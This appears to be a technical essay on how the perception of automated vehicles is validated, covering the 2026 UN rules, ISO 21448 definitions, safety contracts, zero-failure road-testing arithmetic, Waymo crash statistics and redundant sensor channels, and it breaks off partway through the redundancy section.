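The law is moving towards a common standard for these judgements, but it lets the manufacturer set the number. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

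Neither vote puts the rules directly into force. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation No. 185. The draft becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, though individual countries can opt out. Under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the rules. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, a country that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

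According to Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. "Competent" suggests a stricter baseline than the average driver, since the average includes people who drive drunk or tired. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, found no single performance figure that separates a pass from a fail. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describe drafts that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests.

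The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, current consolidated version 24 March 2026) sets out the European Union's approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. United Nations Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. German law goes further and accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). Any weakness in the standard's definitions can therefore affect whether a vehicle is approved.

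### The semantic gap

A competent driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down, expecting a child to follow. Most people would want an automated vehicle to slow down too, but nobody could write out everything they expect of a driver. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between these partly unspoken expectations and the requirements they can use to build and test a system.

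Koopman and Widen describe a collision that shows how serious the gap can be. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. The robotaxi then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. A requirement to detect pedestrians ahead of the car does not cover a person lying beneath it. A human driver would not need a written rule to stay stopped until they knew where the pedestrian was.

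ISO 21448 equates the intended functionality with the specified functionality. Putze and colleagues object that society's demands, engineers' intentions and the written specification can all differ from one another. Machine learning widens the gap, because annotators who don't label people lying on the ground make a safety decision that may not appear in any requirements document.

### A safety contract for detecting pedestrians

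A safety contract has to specify much more than "detect a pedestrian". Burton lists several kinds of guarantee that it can contain: which objects count and at what sizes and distances, how accurate the output must be, how robust it must be to small changes in the image, and how closely confidence scores must match the share of detections that are correct. For example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

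The following contract has illustrative values. It keeps the speed and frame rate of the courier example, 54 km/h and ten frames per second.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | |
| Surroundings | Daylight or street lighting, no fog, clean camera lens |
| Size | Person at least 1 metre tall, including wheelchair users |
| Distance and position | Up to 60 metres ahead, in the lane or within 2 metres of it |
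| Occlusion | At least half of the body visible |
| **Guarantees** | |
| First detection | On the object list within 1.5 seconds of meeting the assumptions |
| Consecutive misses | No more than five successive frames after that |
| Localisation error | At most 0.3 metres sideways and 5% in distance |

The first guarantee is the same as in the courier example. When the 1.5 seconds run out, the car still has 15 metres, or one second, before it must start braking, which leaves time for planning and for the brakes to respond. Five missed frames use up half of that second. Without the limit on sideways error, the object list could show a person standing just inside the lane as someone waiting at the kerb.

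The minimum height determines what the camera must resolve. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1 metre tall is about 17 pixels high at 60 metres (1,000 × 1 / 60), compared with 30 pixels for an adult of 1.8 metres. If tests show that the detector is unreliable below 25 pixels, the developers need a higher-resolution camera or a lower speed. They cannot raise the minimum height to 1.5 metres instead, because the vehicle would still encounter children shorter than that.

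The same applies to occlusion. If a pedestrian hidden between parked cars steps out 15 metres ahead, the perception stack can satisfy its contract and the car can still hit them. The planner therefore needs a matching requirement to slow down where parked cars could hide a pedestrian. Without it, excluding hidden pedestrians from the perception contract improves the detector's results without reducing the risk to them.

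A car usually needs several contracts, and these can conflict. For example, a contract that limits unnecessary braking favours a high confidence threshold, while the contract for pedestrians favours a low one. Burton treats this conflict as an optimisation problem that developers work through iteratively. He expects that for many applications they will find no convincing argument until they restrict the driving conditions or accept that the function will be available less often.

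### The operational profile

A strict contract would have to hold for every input that satisfies its assumptions. No one can prove that for a realistic detector, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold / Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in service, and A, G and M are the assumptions, guarantees and ML system as before. The fraction is the probability that the guarantees hold, given that the assumptions do, and it must reach the acceptance criterion AC. The values of P(i) form the operational profile.

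The profile can decide whether the same software is acceptable. Suppose AC allows one failure per million encounters, and two cities differ only in how often each condition occurs:

| Condition | Failures per million encounters | Share in city A | Share in city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.2 | 90% | 85% |
| Dusk | 2 | 8% | 10% |
| Rain at night | 20 | 2% | 5% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.74** | **1.37** |

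The software meets the criterion in city A but not in city B. Only one encounter in twenty in city B happens in rain at night, but these encounters account for nearly three-quarters of the failures there.

A developer can measure how often it rains at night, but the full profile is hard to measure because it also covers every triggering condition, including couriers with large boxes, people in dinosaur suits, and combinations that nobody has listed. Koopman and Widen describe a possible heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many hazards are each extremely rare but together make up a substantial risk. The profile also changes over time, as it did when electric scooters arrived, and depends on the vehicle's own decisions, since a different route brings different encounters. Burton concludes that any measured failure rate can only approximate the rate in service.

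For practical tests, he uses a simpler measure, the number of contract violations divided by the number of tested inputs that satisfy the assumptions. Every tested input has the same weight, so the selected inputs have to reflect the expected distribution. Testers also want enough difficult cases to find failures. If half of their test encounters take place in rain at night, they find failures much faster, but the raw average no longer estimates the rate in either city. They can correct it by reweighting the conditions, which again requires the profile.

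### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion is the maximum tolerable risk. A validation target is a measurable value that a team uses to argue that it has met the criterion. Here, the criterion might be one contract violation per million encounters, and the targets might include 99% recall for half-hidden children at dusk and a certain distance driven without a violation.

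ISO 21448 lists several principles from which a team can derive a criterion. Besides positive risk balance, they include GAMAB, a French abbreviation for the rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as existing ones, and ALARP, under which developers reduce risk to a level as low as is reasonably practicable. A fourth, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the death rate people already face. All four can lead to numbers, but Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found that the relevant clauses don't require anyone to quantify risk. The initial evaluation also ignores exposure and considers only whether severity and controllability are zero. Putze and colleagues regard this as a step back from the graded scales of ISO 26262 and found no general justification for it.

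Putze and colleagues also found that ISO 21448 defines hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies using the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither it nor ISO 26262 defines. The standard's diagrams explain hazardous behaviour through those same three terms, so a definition taken from them would be circular. The standard also applies acceptance criteria to hazards and behaviours, although its definition of risk refers only to harm. Two teams could therefore count different events against the same criterion. Putze and colleagues suggest starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

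An annex to the standard gives an example of how to derive a target:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of a particular harm, and R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities describe how often that behaviour coincides with a dangerous scenario, how often nobody can then control the situation, and how often the result is severe enough to count. The team solves the equation for R_HB and calculates how much driving without such behaviour would support the claim:

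τ = −ln(1 − α) / R_HB

where τ is the required distance or time and α the desired level of confidence. The formula assumes that the behaviour follows a Poisson distribution.

Putze and colleagues raise three objections. First, the probabilities need further conditions, because the chance of severe harm can depend on the behaviour and the scenario as well as on control. Second, the equation covers only one behaviour and one scenario, although several can lead to the same harm. Third, it takes the three probabilities from field data as if they were independent of the vehicle. In their example, a plate of ice falls from the roof of a truck. The automated car can suffer the same collision by following too closely or by swerving badly to avoid the ice. How often the car drives behind a truck depends on its design, and a system that works only in traffic jams will do so more often.

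They propose adding up all the known paths to the harm:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The sum covers every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to harm H. It may count overlapping cases twice, so it gives an upper bound on the risk, but only if developers have identified every such combination. If the detector misses a pedestrian because of an unknown triggering condition, the sum omits that case, and the true risk can exceed the calculated bound. Putze and colleagues leave the question of how to obtain the individual probabilities to future work.

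### From a limit per kilometre to a limit per encounter

The calculation below for missed pedestrians uses invented but plausible numbers. An encounter here is a situation in which a pedestrian is in the car's path or about to enter it and the car has to react. A miss is an encounter in which the perception stack fails to meet the contract's guarantee on first detection.

| Step | Illustrative value | Result |
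|---|---|---|
| Limit for the whole vehicle | 2 deaths per billion km | 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per km |
| Share given to perception | 50% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per km |
| Share of that for missed pedestrians | 40% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per km |
| Probability that a miss leads to a death | 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ misses per km |
| Frequency of encounters | 1 per 50 km | 2 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter |

The perception stack may miss at most one pedestrian in five million encounters. This limit applies to the complete stack, including fusion and tracking, so the camera detector alone can miss more pedestrians if another sensor detects them.

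The design team chooses both shares. The half of the risk not given to perception has to cover planning errors, failed brakes and everything else, so a team that gives perception 80% must make those other parts safer. The team can also address Koopman and Widen's concern about shifting risk by setting the pedestrian share so that pedestrian deaths stay below their present rate, regardless of the total.

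The last two values are estimates, and an error in either changes the permitted miss probability by the same factor. If encounters occur every 5 kilometres, the permitted probability falls to 2 × 10⁻⁸. If half of all misses are fatal, because the car drives faster than assumed, it falls to 4 × 10⁻⁸. If both are true, it falls to 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one miss in 250 million encounters. A change of route or speed limit can therefore tighten the requirement on the same detector.

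Under the annex's formula for τ, demonstrating even the original limit of 4 × 10⁻⁹ misses per kilometre at 95% confidence requires about 750 million kilometres without a miss.

### Why a miss rate per frame can mislead

The detector may be good enough even if it misses 5% of pedestrians per frame. That is 250,000 times the permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the two rates measure different things.

The car has 16 frames from the moment the pedestrian comes within range until the 1.5 seconds run out. If the tracker needs three matching detections, the stack fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian in at least 14 of them. If misses are independent, the probability of this is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below the limit. But with the same detector, a tracker that needs three detections in a row would fail in about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, roughly sixteen times the limit.

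Misses are rarely independent, because successive frames show almost the same scene. If a pedestrian's dark coat blends into a dark wall in one frame, it probably still does a tenth of a second later. If the detector still misses 5% of frames overall, but has a 90% chance of missing the next frame after a miss, the probability that it misses all of the first 14 frames is 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or about 1.3%. In the extreme case, it detects 19 out of 20 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the twentieth, so its miss rate is 5% per encounter as well as per frame. At 54 km/h, the car covers the 60 metres in four seconds. The detector misses the twentieth pedestrian in all 40 frames, and the car hits them without braking.

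The dangerous cases also barely affect the frame statistics. Suppose a detector's misses are scattered and harmless, except that it misses one pedestrian in five million in every frame. That one person uses up the entire permitted miss probability, yet raises the miss rate per frame only from 5% to about 5.00002%. Fixing the weakness would not noticeably change the detector's recall, while an improvement in recall from 95% to 98% might come entirely from frames that the tracker would have bridged anyway.

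## Why road testing alone cannot establish the failure rate

The most direct way to check a failure rate is to drive and count the failures. If the permitted rate is as low as one death in hundreds of millions of kilometres, most road tests of practical length will end without a death. Testers then need to know how far they must drive without one to support the claim that the rate is within the limit.

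### How far a vehicle must drive without a failure

Suppose a vehicle has a probability p of causing a death in any one kilometre, and what happens in one kilometre does not affect the next. The probability that it drives N kilometres without causing a death is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The tester wants to rule out a rate of p or higher, and chooses α, the largest acceptable chance that a vehicle exactly at the limit gets through the test by luck. Setting e^(−pN) to at most α gives

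N ≥ −ln(α) / p

This is the formula for τ from the annex to ISO 21448, except that α here is the chance of error rather than the confidence level. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0. The value of −ln(α) rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies the formula to German roads, where 3,046 people died in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres driven. To show at 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse than this, it must drive about 750 million kilometres without causing a death. If the vehicle has to be ten times safer than human drivers and perception may use only half of the permitted risk, the permitted rate is 20 times lower and the distance grows to about 15 billion kilometres. A fleet of 100 cars driving day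 and night at 40 km/h would need 21 years for the shorter distance and about 425 years for the longer one.

These are minimum distances. If the fleet causes one death during the test, the distance needed for the same confidence rises from 750 million to about 1.19 billion kilometres. The test also fails many vehicles that are safer than the limit requires. A vehicle with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 750 million kilometres without causing a death, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about one time in four.

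### The number and cost of labelled frames

A driving test of this kind assesses the whole vehicle. Testing the perception stack on its own requires someone to label the recorded scenes. Gottschalk and colleagues, mathematicians at the University of Wuppertal, estimated how many camera frames would need labels by multiplying the following factors.

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
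|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | German traffic data; the high value includes an assumed factor of 10 |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Assumption |
| Statistical confidence | × 3.0 (95%) | × 9.2 (99.99%) | Zero-failure formula |
| Required improvement on human drivers | × 10 | × 100 | Assumption |
| Share of the risk left to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | Assumption |
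| **Frames to label** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | |
| Cost per frame | €0.77 | €22.50 | 5 to 90 minutes at €9.19 to €15 an hour, partly assumed |
| **Total cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** | |

The upper cost shown here is the product of the paper's own factors, but the paper's text gives a tenth of that figure. Even the low estimate is a third of Germany's 2019 gross domestic product of 3.5 trillion euros.

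The high estimate for the number of frames is about 15,000 times the low one, and statistics account for only a factor of three. The rest comes from values that Gottschalk and colleagues chose and mostly call "ad hoc". They recommend further research and public debate on how much safer than people a machine should be, and on how much of the permitted risk to allot to perception. The low estimate also depends on such choices. Dropping the demand for a tenfold improvement and allotting the entire permitted risk to perception would reduce it to 75 billion frames, at a cost of about 58 billion euros, which is still far beyond the budget of any test programme.

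Labelling only the frames that matter would save much more. In the earlier worked example, the perception stack was allowed to miss one pedestrian in five million encounters, so the zero-failure formula requires 15 million encounters without a miss. At 40 frames each, labelling these 600 million frames would cost about 460 million euros at the low price. But testers must first find the encounters in 750 million kilometres of recordings, and they cannot rely on the detector, because its object list omits any pedestrian it missed. Gottschalk and colleagues make no reduction for apparently uneventful frames, for a similar reason. Fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a human would have considered harmless, so a tester who skips such scenes assumes part of what the test is supposed to prove.

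### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

Five years earlier, Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion for the United States in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They distinguished three tasks: showing that the failure rate is below a limit after driving without any failures, measuring the rate to within 20%, and showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate. The table gives the distance each task requires at 95% confidence.

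| Task | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A test without deaths would have to cover 442 million kilometres in the United States. This is less than in Germany because American roads were deadlier, and a higher permitted death rate takes less driving to confirm.

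Measuring a fatality rate precisely takes billions of miles, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers also requires enough miles that chance is unlikely to hide a real improvement. A fleet that was 20% safer would have an even chance of showing it after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. If it were 5% safer, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

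Kalra and Paddock call these results optimistic because the calculations use a fixed, known human death rate. But that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and many injuries and crashes never enter the statistics. Because the human benchmark is uncertain, comparing against it requires even more driving.

### The premises behind the calculation

The case against relying on road tests depends on six premises:

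1. The tolerable failure rate is tiny.
2. The trials, whether kilometres or encounters, are alike and independent.
3. The system stays the same throughout the test.
4. Test conditions match conditions in service.
5. The labels and crash records are correct.
6. Nothing known before the test counts as evidence.

The test is so long because the rate is tiny and earlier knowledge is excluded, so someone who rejects either premise can argue for a shorter one. A tester can trust the result only if the assumptions of independence, a fixed system, matching conditions and correct records hold. If one of them is false, a fleet can complete its 750 million kilometres and still have shown less than the formula implies.

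Failures are unlikely to be independent, because all the cars in a fleet run the same weights. On a foggy morning, the same perception insufficiency can affect dozens of them at once. If failures come in bursts of five on average, bursts are five times rarer than failures, so a test without failures is more likely to be luck, and the fleet needs to drive five times the distance for the same confidence. Driving the same streets every day has a similar effect, since testers learn little about the rest of the city from the thousandth pass.

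A developer who updates the software during a test that lasts decades is no longer testing one system, though it is unclear which updates matter. Labeling errors can hide failures even in a short test. If the annotators and the detector both miss the same one pedestrian in 10,000, the hidden miss rate is 500 times the limit of one in five million.

### Counting injuries, crashes and near misses

The easiest way to shorten the test is to count something more common than deaths. In Germany, counting injuries instead cuts the data required roughly a hundredfold, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. In Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, it reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 3.9 million. In a mailing-list reply to that report, Peter Bishop (2016), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, proposed counting crashes. He argued that seat belts and airbags keep most crashes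 from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. By his reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year would be enough.

The proposal assumes that crashes of automated vehicles are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. But an automated car could crash half as often as human drivers and still hit pedestrians at full speed because it never detects them. If each of its crashes were five times as likely to kill, the car would pass a test based on crashes while causing two and a half times as many deaths.

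Evidence suggests that the mix of crashes does differ between driverless cars and human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes that operators of automated vehicles must report to NHTSA, the American road safety agency, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. A language model classified the driverless crashes from the operators' written accounts. Its errors make the single-vehicle finding look weaker than it is, but Jang could not directly check how it classified turning crashes. It is therefore unsafe to estimate deaths from driverless crashes using a fixed ratio of deaths to crashes taken from human drivers, although the data do not show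 whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

Near misses are more common than collisions, but using them to estimate the collision rate requires a known and stable ratio between the two. A car usually identifies a near miss by calculating how close a road user on its own object list came. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, the pedestrian is not on the list and the car records no near miss, so the worst perception errors are left out of the count. Counting near misses therefore requires a second source, such as a separate sensor or a person watching the video.

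### Simulation that oversamples dangerous scenarios

Ordinary driving consists mostly of easy situations. In a simulation, testers can add difficult ones at will and then reweight the results by the operational profile, as in the earlier example of rain at night. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in service and Q(x) its probability in the simulation, the estimated failure rate over n simulated encounters is

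(1/n) × Σ P(x) / Q(x), summed over the encounters that end in failure

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 in service involves a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk, and testers make this half of 100,000 simulated encounters. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the stack misses the child 50 times, this scenario adds 50 × 0.0002 / 100,000 to the estimated failure rate, or one miss in ten million encounters. On the road, testers would need about 500 million encounters to observe 50 such misses.

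The reduction in testing depends on accurate scenario weights. If the scenario makes up three encounters in 10,000 rather than one, its contribution triples and alone exceeds the limit of one miss in five million. A long road test would sample the scenario at its true frequency, so testers would not need to know that frequency beforehand. They must also assume that simulated images trigger the same insufficiencies as real ones. Gottschalk and colleagues consider synthetic data promising but note that a simulator has a limited stock of objects and too little variety in its surroundings. The estimate also leaves out any scenario that nobody has put into the simulator, however often it occurs in traffic.

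*TeraSim* (2025) reports that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile in about 6,000 simulated test runs, or about once every 240 miles. This is roughly 2,000 times the human rate that the paper uses for comparison. However, the simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the rate excludes the additional crashes that perception errors would cause. It also takes relatively few miles to count crashes this frequent. Measuring the crash rate of a system as good as a human driver would take as many miles in simulation as on the road, unless the simulation oversampled dangerous situations.

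### Giving credit for earlier knowledge

The zero-failure formula treats a vehicle that has passed years of component tests in the same way as one that nobody has ever examined. In a Bayesian analysis, engineers express what they already know as a probability distribution over the failure rate, the prior, and then update it with the test results. In a simple version, the prior is worth b kilometres of driving without a failure. After N more such kilometres, the probability that the rate exceeds the limit p is

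e^(−p(b + N))

and the required test shrinks to −ln(α)/p − b. With earlier evidence worth 500 million kilometres, a German test of 750 million kilometres becomes one of 250 million.

The dispute is then entirely about b. If the 500 million kilometres come from the previous software version, the engineers assume that the new version is no worse. If they come from another city, the engineers assume that the new city is no harder to drive in. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but each needs evidence from outside the calculation.

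The shape of the prior can matter even more. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their vehicle is ten times better than the limit of one death per 250 million kilometres, and otherwise expect it to be ten times worse. After only 75 million kilometres without a death, the probability that it is ten times worse falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The probability falls this far over such a short distance because the engineers ruled out every rate in between. A vehicle that is 50% worse than the limit has a 64% chance of driving 75 million kilometres without causing a death, so the test would be unlikely to expose it.

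A prior can still help a developer if an assessor accepts the reasons for it. The evidence for the prior comes from analysis, component tests and experience with earlier systems, so the developer is no longer relying on road testing alone.

### The record of large driverless fleets

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 test cars, which was larger than any they knew of. Commercial robotaxi fleets have since outgrown that assumption, and this challenges the argument more seriously than any change in the statistics. Waymo reports on its *Waymo Safety Impact* page that, by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in the five American urban areas that the page covers. Waymo's safety update of June 2026 put the total three months earlier at just over 220 million miles. The fleet has now driven almost the 275 million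 miles that RAND's 100 cars would have needed more than twelve years to cover.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
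| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Most of these differences are far too large to be chance. The figures for serious injury or death imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An exact Poisson interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Among injury crashes, Waymo reports a significant reduction for every crash type it lists, the smallest being 48% for rear-end collisions. Among crashes with airbag deployment, the differences for head-on collisions (9 against 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) are not significant.

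An outside analysis reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Because operators must report even trivial contacts, its researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the study also found that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

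Several details of the comparison could make the fleet look safer than it is. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The average human driver may also be too easy a benchmark, partly because many people drive old cars. However, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in insurance data covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out that comparison with Waymo.

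Empty cars are a less obvious problem, since a robotaxi on its way to a customer has no occupants to injure. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless share rises to 44% when only occupied cars are counted. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Pedestrian injuries do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 7 crashes with such injuries against 93 expected, a 93% reduction.

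Part of the original argument therefore no longer holds for large fleets, because a company can now show with road data that a fleet in service has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. This is harder to show for deaths, because Waymo's main comparison groups them with serious injuries, and its total mileage corresponds to only about three deaths at the average American rate of 2013. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet will reach 750 million kilometres within about a year, but it would need about 45 years for the 15 billion kilometres that a limit twenty times stricter requires.

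### From a fleet's crashes to its perception

A crash rate reflects everything that happens between the sensors and the collision, as well as the behaviour of everyone else on the road. Rear-end collisions show how much other drivers contribute. Among those serious enough to count, Jang found that driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% below, and a better pedestrian detector would hardly change that figure.

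Crash counts also omit every perception error that did not cause a crash. The car may have missed a cyclist who was already turning away, or the lidar may have detected someone the camera missed. A fleet can have few crashes because its detectors are accurate or because its cautious driving compensates for their errors. The difference matters when the operator raises the speed or removes a sensor, because errors that were previously harmless may then cause crashes.

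The largest driverless record, Waymo's 437 million kilometres, is too short to confirm that the perception stack meets its requirement. Even if an investigation found that perception was not at fault in any of Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about seven injuries from missed pedestrians per billion kilometres. The earlier worked example allowed only four misses per billion kilometres, whether or not they hurt anyone.

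The record also does not automatically apply to the current software or to other cities. It combines several years of driving and probably many software versions, so the current version has driven only part of the total. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin. The Austin result covers only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had about two crashes at the average rate for the four cities, so it is too little data to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous there. The 100% reduction in serious crashes that Waymo's page lists for Atlanta is also weak evidence, because the benchmark predicts only about two such crashes there. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

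These cities do not get heavy snow, so driving there cannot test the detector in those conditions, no matter how many miles the cars cover. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Other companies cannot use the result as evidence about their own systems. The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because its competitors had not published enough mileage.

Fleet evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release a vehicle. Someone had to approve the first driverless kilometre before any record existed, and the same is true of each new type of vehicle. Waymo bases that decision on its safety case and uses crash data to check it afterwards. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against releasing vehicles without a prior assessment and judging the risk from how the fleet then performs, because other road users would suffer the consequences of a mistake.

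## How far redundant perception channels reduce the testing burden

Aircraft designers also have to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare, and they cannot do it by flying the complete aircraft for billions of hours. One method they use is redundancy, in which several parts do the same job. They show that each part is moderately reliable, then calculate the reliability of the whole. In a car, the parts are perception channels, such as a camera channel and a lidar channel that can each detect a pedestrian without the other. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects a pedestrian, it misses one only when both channels fail in the same encounter.

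### Independent channels

If a miss by one channel makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the joint miss rate is the product of the two rates:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂

If two channels fail independently and each has a miss rate of p, they both miss the same pedestrian at a rate of p², so the limit for each channel is the square root of the system limit. The earlier worked example allowed the perception stack one miss in five million encounters, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Each channel may therefore miss at a rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about once in 2,200 encounters. By the zero-failure formula, confirming this takes about 8,200 encounters per channel if each of the two tests is given half of the permitted 5% chance of error. Testing both channels on separate test sets takes about 16,500 encounters, compared with 15 million for testing the complete stack.

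Gottschalk and colleagues make the same calculation for their low estimate of 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Their limit for perception is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre. Each channel may therefore make a fatal error, meaning one that would kill someone if the car relied on that channel alone, once in about 71,000 kilometres. Confirming this for both channels takes 522,000 kilometres, or 52.2 million frames at one frame every 10 metres. At the low price per frame, the labels would cost about 40 million euros instead of 1.16 trillion. A third independent channel would cut the number of frames to about 2.1 million. (The paper gives 1.54 million, but this figure omits the correction for running three tests at once.)

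### Kilometres or frames

The figure of 52.2 million is based on one trial per kilometre, but the tester labels frames. Counting each frame as a trial makes the system limit per trial a hundred times smaller and reduces the number of frames by a further factor of ten.

| | Kilometre as the trial | Frame as the trial |
|---|---|---|
| System limit per trial | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Limit per channel | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
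| Distance for both tests | 522,000 km | 52,000 km |
| **Frames to label** | **52.2 million** | **5.2 million** |

A direct test of the whole system needs 1.5 trillion frames, whether each trial is an encounter or a single frame. Testing the channels separately takes less driving as the trials get shorter, and with a frame every metre it would take only 16,500 kilometres. This saving requires a stronger assumption, that failures are independent from one frame to the next as well as between channels. In reality, a camera's misses tend to last for many frames, and the lidar can fail at any time during such a run. The encounter is a safer choice of trial because it covers the whole time in which the two failures can coincide.

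### Correlated failures

The product rule no longer holds if both channels tend to miss the same people. Statisticians measure this tendency with the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for channels that always fail together. For two channels with the same miss rate p,

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Since p is small, 1 − p is practically 1, and solving for the joint rate gives

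P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

The table applies this to two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 (p = 0.0001).

| ρ | ρp | p² | Both miss | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 990,000 | 99-fold |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20,000 | 2-fold |

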